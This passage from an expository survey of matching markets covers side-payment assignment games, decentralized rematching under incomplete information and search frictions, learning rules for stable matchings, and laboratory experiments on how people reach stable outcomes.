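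The example has only one stable matching, but many stable ways to divide the payoffs. F1 and W1 will stay apart only if F1's payoff exceeds F2's by at least 2, and F2 and W2 will stay apart only if the difference is at most 4. The best stable division for the firms gives 7 to F1 and 5 to F2, which leaves W1 with 3 and W2 with nothing. The best for the workers gives 8 to W1 and 5 to W2, which leaves F1 with 2 and F2 with nothing.

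Shapley and Shubik prove that every assignment game has two such extremes, just as a market without payments has a firm-optimal and a worker-optimal matching. They also observe that stability usually restricts payoff differences within one side more than the split between the sides. Here each firm's payoff can vary by 5, but the difference between the two firms' payoffs can vary by only 2.

Competition can narrow the range. Shapley and Shubik analyse a classic imaginary market with eight sellers, ten buyers and identical horses, which the traders value at between \$10 and \$30. In a stable outcome, all sales are at the same price, because a seller who received less than some buyer paid would do better by trading with that buyer. Five horses sell, at a price between \$21 and \$21.50.

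The lower limit is what the sixth buyer thinks a horse is worth. He buys nothing, but if he left, the limit would fall to \$20. His presence is worth money to the sellers, who might pay him to stay, yet every stable outcome gives him nothing. Shapley and Shubik regard this as a weakness of the core. Another is that the core does not account for what a group can prevent. Together, the sellers could stop all trade, but this threat does not count because they would earn nothing by carrying it out.

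### How competing wage offers reach a stable outcome

*Job Matching with Heterogeneous Firms and Workers* (Crawford and Knoer, 1981) studies a version of deferred acceptance with wages, through which firms and workers can reach a stable outcome. We measure each wage from the lowest the worker would accept, so a wage of zero is just enough for her to take the job.

Workers respond as in ordinary deferred acceptance, but a firm can make a better offer to a worker who rejected it. Each firm starts from a wage of zero for every worker and makes an offer to the one who would bring it the most profit. If she rejects it, the firm raises its wage for her by one unit and chooses again among all workers.

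In the example, both firms first make offers to W1. At equal wages, F1 would make 3 more with her than with W2, and F2 would make 5 more. They outbid each other until her wage reaches 3, when F1 does just as well by hiring W2 at a wage of 0. F2 then hires W1 at 3. The firms' profits are 7 and 5, their best stable payoffs. If the workers make the offers in the same way, they get their own best stable payoffs. Knoer and Crawford prove that the side making the offers always gets its best stable outcome.

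Wages only rise, and no firm pays more than the surplus, so the process must end. To see that the result is stable, suppose firm $f$ would now have to offer worker $w$ a wage of $p$. The firm chose its current worker instead, so it earns at least $a_{fw} - p$. If $p$ is above zero, $w$ has already rejected $f$'s offer of $p-1$ for one at least as good. Together, the two could therefore gain at most one unit by matching, which is negligible if the units are small.

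*Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (Kelso and Crawford, 1982) extends the result to firms that hire several workers. The extension requires a wage version of substitutable preferences, under which a rise in one worker's wage never makes a firm stop wanting to hire another.

### Bargaining without rules or much information

The wage process still has rules about who makes offers and requires workers to hold them. Chen and colleagues' work on competitive salaries drops both rules. Pairs rematch at random, as in the markets without payments, but each new pair also divides its surplus so that neither partner loses and at least one gains. If money comes in whole units and the chance of each possible deal stays above a fixed minimum, the market again reaches a stable outcome with probability one.

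Roth and Vande Vate's construction does not carry over directly to matching with side payments, because a firm can change workers without becoming better off. Suppose there are two firms and three workers, and any firm and worker can produce 10 together. Each firm employs one worker and keeps 4, leaving 6 for the worker. The unmatched worker offers one firm the same 4 and replaces its worker, keeping 6 for herself. The displaced worker then does the same at the other firm, and the deals continue to alternate between the firms. After six deals, the matches and payoffs are the same as at the start.

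Chen and colleagues construct a path out of such cycles. Whenever workers cycle among the same firms, a series of deals raises each of those firms' payoffs by one unit. These increases must end, because no firm can get more than its surplus. In this market they continue until the firms get all 10 and the workers get nothing, since an unmatched worker would otherwise undercut one who has a job.

*Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games* (Nax and Pradelski, 2012) shows that agents can also reach the core when each knows only its own payoffs and the least it is currently willing to accept. In its model, agents meet at random, make bids and match if both expect to gain. Matched agents sometimes ask for more, and single agents sometimes lower their demands.

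Nax, Pradelski and Young's (2013) *The Evolution of Core Stability in Decentralized Matching Markets*, an earlier version, gives an example of why lower demands help. A firm employs a worker with whom it produces 1, although it could produce 2 with another worker, who is single because she asks for too much. As she lowers her demand one unit at a time, the better match becomes possible without either side knowing the other's values.

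Nax and Pradelski find that when small random shocks keep disturbing payoffs, the process favours divisions in which partners split the difference between the most and the least each could get without making the outcome unstable. In the two-by-two example, one such division gives F1 5, W2 2, F2 2 and W1 6. F1 and W1 have 11 between them and F2 and W2 have 4, in each case one more than the pair could produce together. In the earlier division, F1 and W1 had exactly 10, so the smallest loss to either could have broken up the matching. The more equal divisions last because they are harder to upset, even though nobody in the model cares about fairness.

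This kind of adjustment may take exponentially long, as *Market sentiments and convergence dynamics in decentralized assignment economies* points out. *Evolutionary dynamics and fast convergence in the assignment game* shows that it takes only polynomial time if firms sometimes change their prices more slowly than workers and sometimes more quickly.

### Side payments in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people are better at finding the right partners than the right payments. In *Paying to Match*, Agranov, Dianat and colleagues (2026) had 192 participants play ten rounds each in markets with three people on each side. Anyone could offer a partner a share of the surplus, and matches stayed open to better offers until 30 seconds passed without activity.

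Each side had a low, a medium and a high type. In some sessions, matching like with like produced the greatest total, and equal shares were stable. Other sessions used these surpluses, in tokens worth ten cents:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 32 | 56 |
| Medium | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| High | 56 | 64 | 72 |

Here the best matching pairs each high type with a low type and the two medium types with each other, for a total of 160. Equal shares would give each high type 28, but the two high types could produce 72 together, or 36 each. To keep them from leaving to pair with each other, their low-type partners must accept much less than half.

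In half of the sessions, participants knew every pair's surplus. In the others, each participant knew only the three surpluses they could produce, but not which partner went with each.

| Best matching | Information | Reached best matching | Stable outcome | Best matching, no pair could gain over 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | Complete | 94% | 78% | 93% |
| High with low | Complete | 73% | 14% | 58% |
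| Like with like | Incomplete | 84% | 54% | 78% |
| High with low | Incomplete | 39% | 3% | 19% |

With complete information, many of the unstable outcomes were only a few tokens away from stability. Payments raised the total even where stability was rare. If partners in the high-with-low market had to share equally, the only stable matching would pair like with like and produce 128 tokens. Participants who knew all the surpluses produced an average total of 157.5.

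Incomplete information continued to worsen outcomes even though participants learned a lot as they matched and rematched. In about nine in ten of these markets, everyone on at least one side knew by the end what they could produce with each possible partner. Agranov and colleagues find that behaviour fits a simple rule in which people stop looking once they reach a payoff they consider good enough. This would explain why some profitable deals never happened, and it departs from the theory, in which agents act on every gain.

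He, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Matching with Transfers*, tested more directly whether equal shares matter. They recruited 426 participants in Shanghai, in two waves, and told everyone all the surpluses. The balanced markets had three participants on each side and the same maximum total surplus, but equal shares were stable in only half of them. In the second wave, with no fixed time limit, groups reached the best matching 96 per cent of the time and a stable outcome 74 to 86 per cent of the time when equal shares were stable. When equal shares were not stable, groups reached the best matching 44 to 50 per cent of the time and a stable outcome 2 to 16 per cent of the time. Whether the best matching paired like with like had less effect.

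People may prefer equal shares because they seem fair or obvious, but He and colleagues show that self-interest can also lead to equal shares. In their bargaining model, equal shares are the only equilibrium outcome when they are stable and the players lose almost nothing by waiting. Each pair bargains as if it were alone, because neither partner has an outside option good enough to affect the split.

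He and colleagues also ran markets with four participants on one side, two of them interchangeable. One of the four has to stay unmatched, so in a stable outcome the interchangeable participant who finds a partner gets nothing. This almost never happened in the experiment. Even in the second wave, these participants averaged between 3 and 11 units when they had a partner in the best matching. The bargaining model allows for this, because two competitors can both hold out for a positive share if each expects undercutting to set off full competition.

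## Unknown preferences, search and changing populations

A blocking pair upsets a matching only if its two members can find each other and know that both would gain. Most of the models so far assume both conditions. But in Agranov and colleagues' experiment, participants who did not know all the surpluses reached stable outcomes much less often.

### Workers of unknown quality

Private preferences alone do not change which matchings are stable. If a firm knows what a worker is worth to it, it can make her an offer without knowing how she ranks it, and her answer shows whether she prefers it to her current match. Liu (2023), in *Matching with Incomplete Information*, confirms that when all agents know their own values, stability with private information is the same as ordinary stability. The difficulty arises when a firm cannot see a worker's quality until it employs her, and so does not know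 beforehand what she is worth to it.

*Stable Matching with Incomplete Information* (Liu, Mailath and colleagues, 2013) defines stability when each firm knows its own worker's quality but not the quality of other firms' workers. Everyone knows the firms' qualities, who works where, and for what payment. A firm can also learn something about other firms' workers from the fact that nobody has left.

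In an example from Liu, firms L, M and H have qualities 2, 4 and 5. Everyone knows that one worker has quality 1, one has 2 and one has 3. A firm and its worker each get half the product of their qualities, adjusted by a payment from the firm to the worker. A negative payment means the worker pays the firm.

| | Firm L | Firm M | Firm H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | r | s | t |
| Worker's quality | 1 | 3 | 2 |
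| Payment to worker | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Worker's payoff | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Firm's payoff | 1 | 4 | 7 |

M and t now get a total of 7 but could produce 8 together, so both would gain if t moved to M and paid M a little less than 1. But M knows only that its own worker has quality 3, so t could have quality 1 or 2. If t had quality 1, M would lose from the deal. Her willingness to move doesn't help M tell which quality she has, because a worker of quality 1 in her position would be even more eager to move.

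M can work out t's quality by thinking about H. If t had quality 1, r would have quality 2. H would know that it employed the worst worker, and therefore that r was better. H and r would have 6.5 between them and could produce 10 together, so they would leave their partners for each other. Since they have not done so, t has quality 2, and M can safely hire her.

The general definition repeats this reasoning. An outcome here includes the workers' true qualities as well as the matching and the payments.

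1. Start with all individually rational outcomes.
2. Remove an outcome if some worker and firm could agree on a payment at which she gains and the firm is certain to gain. The firm must gain under every list of qualities that fits its own worker's quality, makes the other worker willing to move, and belongs to an outcome not yet removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The remaining outcomes are stable. In the example, the first round removes the imagined outcome in which t has quality 1, and the second removes the actual outcome.

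Every outcome that is stable in the ordinary sense remains stable here, because a firm can never rule out the true qualities, and no pair would gain by leaving if the qualities were the true ones. A stable outcome therefore always exists. Some outcomes that would be unstable under full information are also stable here. In a smaller example from Liu and colleagues, a worker of quality 3 works for a firm of quality 1, and a worker of quality 2 works for a firm of quality 2. Workers get the sum of the two qualities and firms get the product. Swapping workers would raise the total from 15 to 16, but the better firm thinks the other firm's worker may have quality 1, in which case hiring her would be a mistake. Moving to the better firm is worth one unit to her whatever her quality, so no payment would attract only a good worker.

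Such payments exist if better workers gain more from moving to a better firm. Liu and colleagues prove that every stable outcome then maximizes total surplus, if payoffs rise with quality and the surplus of a match has the same property. The division of the surplus may still differ from what full information would allow.

The requirement that a firm be certain to gain makes the definition very permissive. Chen and Hu (2018), in *Learning by Matching*, describe an unmatched firm and an unmatched worker. She would gain 1 from a match, while the firm would gain 1 if she is good and lose 1 if she is bad. Staying apart is stable by this definition even if she is good and the firm is almost sure of it. A real firm would hire her, with no payment between them, if it thought the odds were better than even. Liu and colleagues chose the strict requirement to exclude only outcomes that are certain to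 break up, whatever firms believe. Their stable outcomes are therefore those that might last, and some will last only if firms are very pessimistic.

Giving agents explicit beliefs does not remove the problem when both sides have private information. In another of Liu's examples, two agents are each good or bad with equal probability, and each knows only its own type. A partnership gives each of them 1 if both are good and −2 otherwise. A good agent expects $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-2) = -\tfrac12$ from matching and stays alone, so two good agents may never match. Talking would solve this, because a bad agent would lose 2 with any partner and so has no reason to claim to be good. Two good agents can therefore believe each other.

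With private information, a stable matching may also lie outside the core. Two firms that pool their knowledge know the qualities of two workers, so a larger group may find a gain that no pair could be sure of.

### Rematching while firms learn

Roth and Vande Vate's theorem assumes that pairs can recognise their gains. Chen and Hu (2020), in *Learning by matching*, prove a version for firms that learn about workers as the market moves. At each step, one of two things happens:

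- If some pair blocks the matching given what the firm knows, one such pair rematches. The firm sees its new worker's quality, and the other firms rule out any qualities under which the two would not have made the deal.
- If no pair blocks, all firms rule out any qualities under which some pair would have.

The process stops when no pair blocks and firms can learn nothing more from the absence of a blocking pair. If payments come in whole units and blocking pairs are chosen at random, the process stops with probability one, whatever the initial matching and information.

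The proof builds up a group with no blocking pair inside it, like the agents in the room. New information can interrupt the construction only when a firm employs a worker whose quality it did not know. Firms never forget what they learn, and there are finitely many workers, so the interruptions must end.

This process can stop at exactly the outcomes that Liu and colleagues define as stable. These include the one where the firm and the good worker stay apart, so agents may miss some gains even when the process converges. *A Theory of Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (Chen and Hu, 2023) extends the definition to markets where both sides have private information.

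### Meeting at random

Even agents who know their preferences may have to wait to meet each other. In a search model, firms and workers meet at random, and each pair must decide immediately whether to match and leave the market. An agent who turns someone down must wait for another meeting.

Suppose firm $f$ meets worker $w$ at rate $\lambda_w$, she accepts it with probability $a_w(f)$, and the match is worth $u_f(w)$ to it. Unmatched agents leave the market at rate $\delta$ and get nothing. If $v_f$ is the value of continuing to search, the firm accepts anyone worth more than $v_f$ and rejects anyone worth less, where

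$$\delta v_f = \sum_w \lambda_w\, a_w(f)\, \max\{u_f(w) - v_f,\, 0\}.$$

The left side is the firm's loss from the risk of having to leave, and the right side is its expected gain from meetings. Workers have the same kind of threshold. When meetings become very frequent, a firm loses little by waiting for the best worker who reliably accepts it, so its threshold rises to about her value. We would then expect no firm and worker to prefer each other to what they end up with.

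Hiroyuki Adachi proved in 2003 that equilibria approach stable matchings as the loss from delay shrinks to zero, in a model where an identical newcomer replaces every agent who matches. Lauermann and Nöldeke (2014), in *Stable marriages and search frictions*, study steady states, in which as many agents of each kind enter the market as leave it. They find that equilibria are guaranteed to approach a stable matching only if the market has exactly one stable matching. If it has several, equilibria can also approach random outcomes that are unstable and inefficient.

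The two-firm example shows how this can happen. Let a first choice be worth 3, a second choice 2 and being alone 0, and let each agent meet each possible partner at rate $\lambda$. Suppose all agents accept their first choice, but accept their second choice only with probability $2\delta/\lambda$. Every firm-worker pair is a first choice for one member and a second choice for the other, so each pair forms at rate $2\delta$. An agent therefore gets its first choice with probability 2/5, its second with probability 2/5, and leaves alone with probability 1/5. The expected value is

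$$\tfrac25(3) + \tfrac25(2) + \tfrac15(0) = 2.$$

Agents expect a payoff of 2 from continuing to search, which is exactly what a second choice is worth, so they are willing to accept second choices only some of the time. Both stable matchings give one side 3 and the other 2, so either would be better than searching for one side and no worse for the other. Faster meetings do not help, because agents become choosier at the same rate.

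### How much agents have to tell one another

Even if agents can all contact one another at once, they may still need to exchange a lot of information. Suppose there are $n$ firms and $n$ workers, all acceptable to one another, and firm $i$ employs worker $i$. The agents want to check whether this matching is stable. To make this easier, suppose all the firms share their rankings with each other, and all the workers do the same.

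The firms can then list every pair $(i,j)$ in which firm $i$ prefers worker $j$ to its own worker. The workers can list every pair in which worker $j$ prefers firm $i$ to her own firm. The matching is stable exactly when no pair is on both lists. Depending on the rankings, each list could be any subset of the $n(n-1)$ possible pairs.

Checking whether two lists share an item is a standard problem in the theory of communication, called set disjointness. In the worst case, the two parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of possible items, even if they can use randomness and make occasional mistakes. So checking stability can take on the order of $n^2$ bits.

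Yannai Gonczarowski, Noam Nisan, Rafail Ostrovsky and Will Rosenbaum proved in 2015 that finding a stable matching also takes on the order of $n^2$ bits in the worst case. Deferred acceptance needs at most $n^2 - n + 1$ offers, and naming the firm and worker in each takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. So no other procedure can improve on its worst case by much more than a logarithmic factor. We can infer little from this bound about easier markets, such as those with random rankings and equal numbers of firms and workers, where deferred acceptance usually needs far fewer offers.

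### Discovering preferences by trial

In online labour markets, a firm may not know its own ranking of workers until it has tried several. In a common model, every firm makes an offer to one worker in each round. Workers know their own rankings, and each accepts the best offer she gets. A firm that hires someone observes how much the match was worth in that round, perhaps with random error. A rejected firm learns only that the worker rejected it. Firms cannot see other firms' offers or communicate with them.

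Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings*, treat each round as a game between the firms. If there are as many firms as workers and everyone is acceptable to the other side, the stable matchings are exactly the game's Nash equilibria in which no firm randomises. Unlike in the game of written notes, a firm in a blocking pair can match with the worker by changing only its own offer, because workers automatically accept a better offer.

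In their first learning rule, each firm keeps a score for every worker and usually makes offers to those with high scores, but sometimes tries a worker at random. When a worker accepts, the firm divides the value it observed by the probability with which it chose her, and adds the result to her score. Without this division, workers could fall behind just because the firm seldom tries them.

The strongest guarantee for this rule covers markets where mutual first choices can be removed one after another until nobody is left. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number in which the offers do not form the stable matching is at most of the order of

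$$\frac{n^3}{c^{\,n+2}}\log T + \frac{n^2}{c}\log^3 T,$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. All values lie between 0 and 1, and $c$ is one eighth of either the smallest difference between two workers' values to the same firm or the smallest value of a stable match, whichever is less. The number of mistakes grows slowly with time but may grow exponentially with the size of the market. Since $c$ is at most 1/8, the factor in front of $\log T$ is at least 69 trillion for ten firms. To set the rule up as the theorem requires, firms must also know $n$, $c$ and $T$ in advance.

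For other markets, Etesami and Srikant prove that if all firms' choices get close enough to a stable matching, they are very likely to stay close and converge to it. The result does not show that they will ever get that close. Under a second rule, each firm mostly repeats one offer for a long episode while occasionally trying others, then may switch to a worker who was clearly better on average. With long enough episodes and rare enough experiments, the probability that the market is at a stable matching in any sufficiently late round can be made as close to one as desired. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

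*Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) proves the same kind of result for the firm-optimal matching in particular. In its rule, a contented firm repeats its last successful offer and occasionally tries another worker. If the firm's payoff falls for two rounds in a row, it withdraws from the market and only rarely tries to return. Contented firms also withdraw occasionally even when their payoffs have not fallen.

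These withdrawals let the market leave stable matchings that are worse for firms. Suppose the two-firm example is in the worker-optimal matching, F1-W2 and F2-W1. If F1 withdraws, W2 is free to accept F2, which prefers her to W1. That frees W1, F1's favourite, and F1 can hire her when it returns. In the firm-optimal matching, a withdrawal doesn't start this rematching, because the other firm already has its first choice.

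The rule works for any set of strict rankings, but firms must observe the value of each match without random error. All of them must also use the same rule and the same rate of experimentation. Neither paper shows that a self-interested firm would want to do so, especially since the rule can require it to leave a good worker for no reason. The theorem again gives no speed of convergence. In Shah and colleagues' simulation with three firms and three workers, the share of runs at some stable matching levelled off within 10,000 rounds, but the share at the firm-optimal one was still rising after that.

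### Departures nobody announces

A stable matching may become unstable when someone leaves the market, and the remaining agents may not notice. Chen and colleagues, whose protocol reruns deferred acceptance from time to time, illustrate this with two firms, P and Q, and two workers, a and b. Both firms prefer a. Worker a prefers P, and b prefers Q.

While both firms are present, the stable matching is P-a, Q-b. If P leaves, Q should hire a. But b keeps accepting Q's offers, so Q notices no change. Q can find out that P has left only by making an offer to a. If P is still there, a rejects the offer, and the test has disrupted a stable matching by leaving Q with nobody for that round.

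This dilemma depends on the rule that only firms make offers. In most real markets, a would notice that P had gone and could contact Q herself.

Under that rule, firms have to choose between noticing departures quickly and leaving a correct matching alone. Chen and colleagues measure how fast a protocol recovers by a function $g$. If the last arrival or departure is in round $t_*$, the share of later rounds with the wrong matching must fall below any chosen level within a time proportional to $g(t_*)$. They compare each round's matching with the firm-optimal one for the firms then present. Let $N_g(T)$ be the number of values below $T$ in the sequence that begins at a fixed starting value and repeatedly replaces $t$ by $t + g(t)$. With $K$ workers, their protocol has the wrong matching in at most the order of

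$$g(t_*) + K^2 N_g(T)$$

of the first $T$ rounds. They also prove that every protocol with recovery speed $g$, even one that uses chance, has an expected number of wrong rounds of at least the order of

$$t_* + N_g(T)$$

in some market.

The lower bound follows from the dilemma in the example. Until Q makes an offer to a, it cannot tell whether P has left. A protocol that recovers quickly after a real departure must therefore also make Q test regularly when nobody has left, and each test uses a round.

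If $g(t) = t$, then $N_g(T)$ grows like $\log T$, and the two bounds differ only by the factor $K^2$ on that term. Slower recovery allows fewer tests. For $K = 2$, the sequence starts at 64, and $N_g$ for a million rounds is 14 with $g(t) = t$ but only 2 with $g(t) = t^2$. However, with $g(t) = t^2$, recovery after a last departure in round 1,000 may take on the order of a million rounds instead of a thousand.

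Both bounds assume that arrivals and departures eventually stop. The upper bound allows the matching to be wrong in every round up to $t_*$, so it guarantees nothing in a market where agents keep coming and going.

Chen and colleagues also study the case where departures are hidden and preferences on both sides are unknown. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two partners' values to the same agent, the expected number of wrong rounds is at most on the order of $t_* + K^4 \log T/\Delta^2$. The factor $\log T/\Delta^2$ is unavoidable even if nobody leaves, because agents need many observations to tell two nearly equal partners apart.

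### Experiences that change what agents want

Agents may also change their minds about a partner for reasons they could not have foreseen. Schipper and Zhang cite a study of employees at a financial institution in which unexpected shocks, but not expected ones, predicted who left. In their model, agents can be unaware of a characteristic, so they do not consider it as a possibility. Being in a particular matching can make them aware of it and change their rankings.

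In one of their examples, firms 1 and 2 both prefer worker v to worker u, and both workers prefer firm 1. The stable matching is 1-v, 2-u. While employing v, firm 1 discovers something it had never thought about and now prefers u. Worker u leaves firm 2 for firm 1, and firm 2 hires v. The first matching was stable for the preferences agents had at the time, but it gave firm 1 the experience that changed its preferences and led to the new matching.

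Schipper and Zhang therefore look for a *self-confirming outcome*, a stable matching in which agents discover nothing that would change their awareness. They also change the definition of a blocking pair so that two agents leave their partners only if both believe that they would both gain, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. Suppose firm 1 comes to prefer u, but u is unaware of the reason and thinks firm 1 still prefers v. Firm 1 and u would both gain by matching, but they stay apart because u does not know that firm 1 would gain.

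Random rematching with a little friction reaches a self-confirming outcome with probability one. In the model, agents never lose awareness and there are finitely many things to become aware of, so their preferences eventually stop changing. The result would not cover agents whose tastes keep shifting back and forth. Some agents may remain unaware of some things forever, because the final matching never gives them the relevant experience.

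Communication can change this, because if firm 1 tells u what it has discovered, the two may realise that they would both gain. Schipper and Zhang call such communication flirting and prove that the process still converges when agents can do it. The outcome must then also remain stable whatever agents could usefully tell one another.

Schipper and Zhang show that an agent that leaves its partner after such a discovery can end up better off, worse off or no different by its new preferences, even in the same market with the same starting point. The same is true of the partner it leaves.

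## What laboratory and real markets show

Theorems show that random rematching can take exponentially long and that strategic agents may have reasons not to work down their lists, but people may behave differently from the agents in these models. In an experiment, researchers pay participants according to whom they match with, so the researchers know everyone's ranking and can check the outcome for blocking pairs. In real markets they seldom know the rankings, and much of the evidence comes from seeing which ways of hiring last and which break down.

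### Free markets with known payoffs

Echenique and colleagues ran markets with eight participants on each side, here called firms and workers. A screen showed what everyone would earn from every possible match, 128 numbers in all, and who was currently matched with whom. Anyone could make an offer to anyone on the other side, one at a time, even while matched. The recipient had ten seconds to answer, and accepting a new offer ended any earlier match. The market closed after 30 seconds without an offer, and only the final match counted for pay.

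These rules come close to the ideal market of the theory, where nothing stops a blocking pair from matching. Of 85 markets, 75 (88 per cent) ended in a stable matching. On average this took 46 offers, fewer than the 64 possible pairs, and the final matching was in place in under two minutes. In the other ten markets, about a fifth of the participants belonged to a blocking pair.

The failures were most common where little money was at stake. In 20 of the markets, everyone had three stable partners. In ten of these, each step down the ranking cost at least one side 70 cents, and all ten ended stable. In the other ten, each step cost both sides only 20 cents, and five ended stable. Some participants may have stopped looking once the remaining gains were small.

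The same 20 markets show which stable matching people reach when they have a choice. Of the 15 stable outcomes, 12 were the median stable matching, and none was firm-optimal or worker-optimal. Participants could hardly have aimed for the median, since finding it in a table of 128 numbers is almost impossible without a computer. The pattern of offers suggests how they got there:

| Offer to | Share of all offers | Share accepted |
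|---|---|---|
| Best stable partner | 34% | 27% |
| Median stable partner | 27% | 75% |
| Worst stable partner | 7% | 82% |

People most often made offers to their best stable partners. For those partners, the match would have been their worst stable one, and they usually refused. Offers to the median stable partner were nearly as common and were accepted far more often.

To test whether the median matching is common only because both sides can make offers, Echenique and colleagues ran 43 markets in which only firms could. Stability fell to 60 per cent. In markets where most people had two stable partners and nobody had more, 86 per cent of the stable outcomes were firm-optimal, up from 27 per cent when both sides made offers. In markets where everyone had three stable partners, however, four of the five stable outcomes were still the median matching.

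### What the size of payoffs changes

Stability depends only on how agents rank their partners, but the amounts of money affected which stable matching people reached. Echenique and colleagues conclude that the side with more to lose from a worse partner tends to do better. Results from the markets with three stable partners support this only modestly. When each step down the ranking cost both sides 20 cents, 24 per cent of final pairs were the worker's best stable match and 11 per cent were the firm's. When each step cost workers 70 cents, the shares were 20 per cent and zero. They were 37 per cent and zero when every matched worker received a flat one-dollar bonus, which doesn't change the cost of a worse partner. Chance may explain much of this, because there were only five markets of each kind and the pairs within a market depend on one another.

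The evidence on equality is clearer. In the markets with two stable partners, participants tended towards whichever of the firm-optimal and worker-optimal matchings spread payoffs more evenly. When the firm-optimal matching was the less equal of the two, 12 per cent of markets ended there and 35 per cent at the worker-optimal matching. When it was the more equal, 44 per cent ended there and 6 per cent at the worker-optimal matching.

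People did not give up stability for equality, though. Four markets had an unstable matching that paid everyone the same and produced about as much in total as the stable one, but none of them ended in that matching.

### How people stayed out of loops

In the markets with five stable matchings, simulated random rematching took 682 matches on average and returned to an earlier matching 17 times. Participants made about 25 matches and returned to an earlier matching about twice. This advantage appeared only in the harder markets. In markets with a single stable matching, participants returned to an earlier matching more often than the simulation did, 1.2 times compared with 0.4.

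Echenique and colleagues find it difficult to say exactly how people avoided the loops, but two habits probably helped. Participants aimed their offers at people who would gain a lot from the match. They also refused 37 per cent of the offers that would have made them better off immediately, perhaps hoping for a better one. Waiting for a better partner is enough to break the loop in the two-firm example.

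A simulation in which more profitable pairs form more often came close to the number of matches and repeats in the hard markets. In the easier markets, it settled much faster than real participants did, so a preference for large gains cannot be the whole explanation.

### Costs, commitment and private preferences

Real markets lack most of these conveniences. Pais, Pintér and Veszteg (2017), in *Decentralized Matching Markets With(out) Frictions*, removed them one at a time, in markets with five or ten people on each side. In some sessions participants saw only their own payoffs. In some, each offer cost 4 units of experimental money, while moving up one place in the ranking was worth 10. An offer that would gain one place was then worth making only if the chance of acceptance was above 40 per cent. In others, acceptance was final, and the pair left the market. The share of markets that ended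 stable was as follows:

| | 5 a side, all payoffs known | 5 a side, own payoffs only | 10 a side, all payoffs known | 10 a side, own payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free offers, no commitment | 69% | 82% | 28% | 6% |
| Costly offers | 58% | 31% | 28% | 0% |
| Binding acceptance | 53% | 71% | 17% | 22% |

Each figure comes from 45 markets for the small markets and only 18 for the large ones. Private preferences on their own had no statistically significant effect on stability. Participants who did not know one another's payoffs learned about them by making more offers, about 30 per small market instead of 22. When making offers cost money, they made only 13, and stability fell to 31 per cent.

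Making acceptances binding harmed stability less than costly offers did, and it raised total payoffs. Every small market with binding acceptances reached at least 80 per cent of the greatest possible total. When acceptances were not binding, 84 per cent of the small markets with known payoffs did. People who cannot take back an acceptance may choose more carefully, and an unstable matching can produce a higher total than a stable one.

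The fall from 69 to 28 per cent in the larger markets is harder to reconcile with the results of Echenique and colleagues, who found 8 of 12 markets stable with 15 people on each side. Low stakes may be part of the reason. Participants in Pais and colleagues' experiment lost between 25 and 29 euro cents for each step down the ranking, close to the 20 cents in the markets where Echenique and colleagues found half the outcomes unstable. The eight-minute limit in the large markets may also have contributed. The 88 per cent figure comes from small markets with good information and free offers, so it can't be assumed to hold in a labour market with thousands of posts.

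In the small markets with known payoffs and no frictions that Pais and colleagues studied, two of the three sets of preferences allowed a median stable matching. By their figures, about 15 of 19 stable outcomes in those two sets were the median, nearly the same share as in Echenique and colleagues' experiment. Pais and colleagues instead contrast their results with that experiment, reporting that 52 per cent of stable outcomes across all three sets were best for one side. But the third set has only two stable matchings, so every stable outcome there had to be best for one side. That set accounts for about 12 of the 16 outcomes that were best for one side.

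### Six people with two partners each

Comola and Fafchamps (2017) studied a harder problem in *An Experimental Study on Decentralized Networked Markets*. Six people formed a single group, and each could link with any of the others, up to two at a time. Players took turns making offers and could drop a link for a better one. A game ended when a full round of turns changed nothing, or after eight rounds.

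Of 96 games, 83 (about 86 per cent) reached a stable set of links. In the 13 that did not, 70 per cent of the links still belonged to a stable set, compared with around 37 per cent if players had formed links at random.

As with roommates, a group like this may have no stable outcome, so Comola and Fafchamps used only payoffs that allowed one. They also simulated players who make and accept every offer that raises their payoff, and these players reached a stable outcome in every game used. The experiment shows that people stay close enough to this simple behaviour for it to work, without needing to calculate the solution. Because the games were all chosen to have a stable outcome, the experiment gives no reason to think that one-sided markets generally settle.

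Players rarely acted against their immediate interest. They did so in only 70 of the 2,340 cases where they dropped a link or made an offer on their turn. Of 2,305 answers to offers, 155 turned down an improvement, and in 94 of these the player had room for another link and nothing to lose by accepting. Comola and Fafchamps attribute such refusals partly to resentment, since players were reluctant to accept offers from people who had let them down earlier in the game. Players who spent a long time studying others' payoffs also made more mistakes, perhaps because they were looking for a clever strategy in a game that did not reward one.

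As in Pais and colleagues' experiment, knowing others' payoffs did not make stability more likely. It did save time, because informed players made fewer offers that were rejected.

### Why a structured procedure did worse

Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016), in *Clearinghouses for two-sided matching*, found that people did worse under the rules of deferred acceptance than in a free market, even though the procedure always ends in a stable matching if everyone follows their true preferences. Participants acted out the procedure turn by turn, again with eight people on each side and known payoffs. One side proposed and the other held or rejected, and nobody could propose to the same person twice. Only 48 per cent of 120 markets ended in a stable matching.

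The receivers mostly followed the procedure and kept the best offer they had. But on about a third of their turns, the proposers skipped the best person they had not yet tried instead of working down their lists. They did so far more often when they expected a refusal. They skipped that person 6.5 per cent of the time when she ranked them first and 53 per cent of the time when she ranked them last. In theory they had no reason to skip anyone, because under these rules a rejected proposer loses only a turn.

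Passing over workers who would have refused anyway does no harm, but a firm can skip too far down its list. In the hiring example, suppose firm A plays safe and makes its first offer to z, who ranks A first. B makes an offer to x, and C to y. No worker rejects an offer, so the procedure ends after one round with B-x, C-y, A-z, the matching that A and y block. A cannot make y an offer while z is holding its first one, and y is not allowed to approach A.

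In a free market, a blocking pair can match after one more offer from either member. Participants in the free markets also skipped names, in about 32 per cent of their offers, so more orderly behaviour cannot explain their better results. But they could repair their mistakes, whereas only 8 of the 62 clearinghouse markets that ended unstable had a blocking pair that the rules still allowed to form.

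The free markets in which only firms made offers fit this explanation. Their rate of 60 per cent is much closer to 48 than to 88, which suggests that it matters a good deal whether both members of a blocking pair can initiate a match. But the comparison is only rough, because the experiments used different payoffs.

### Ever earlier offers in the market for new doctors

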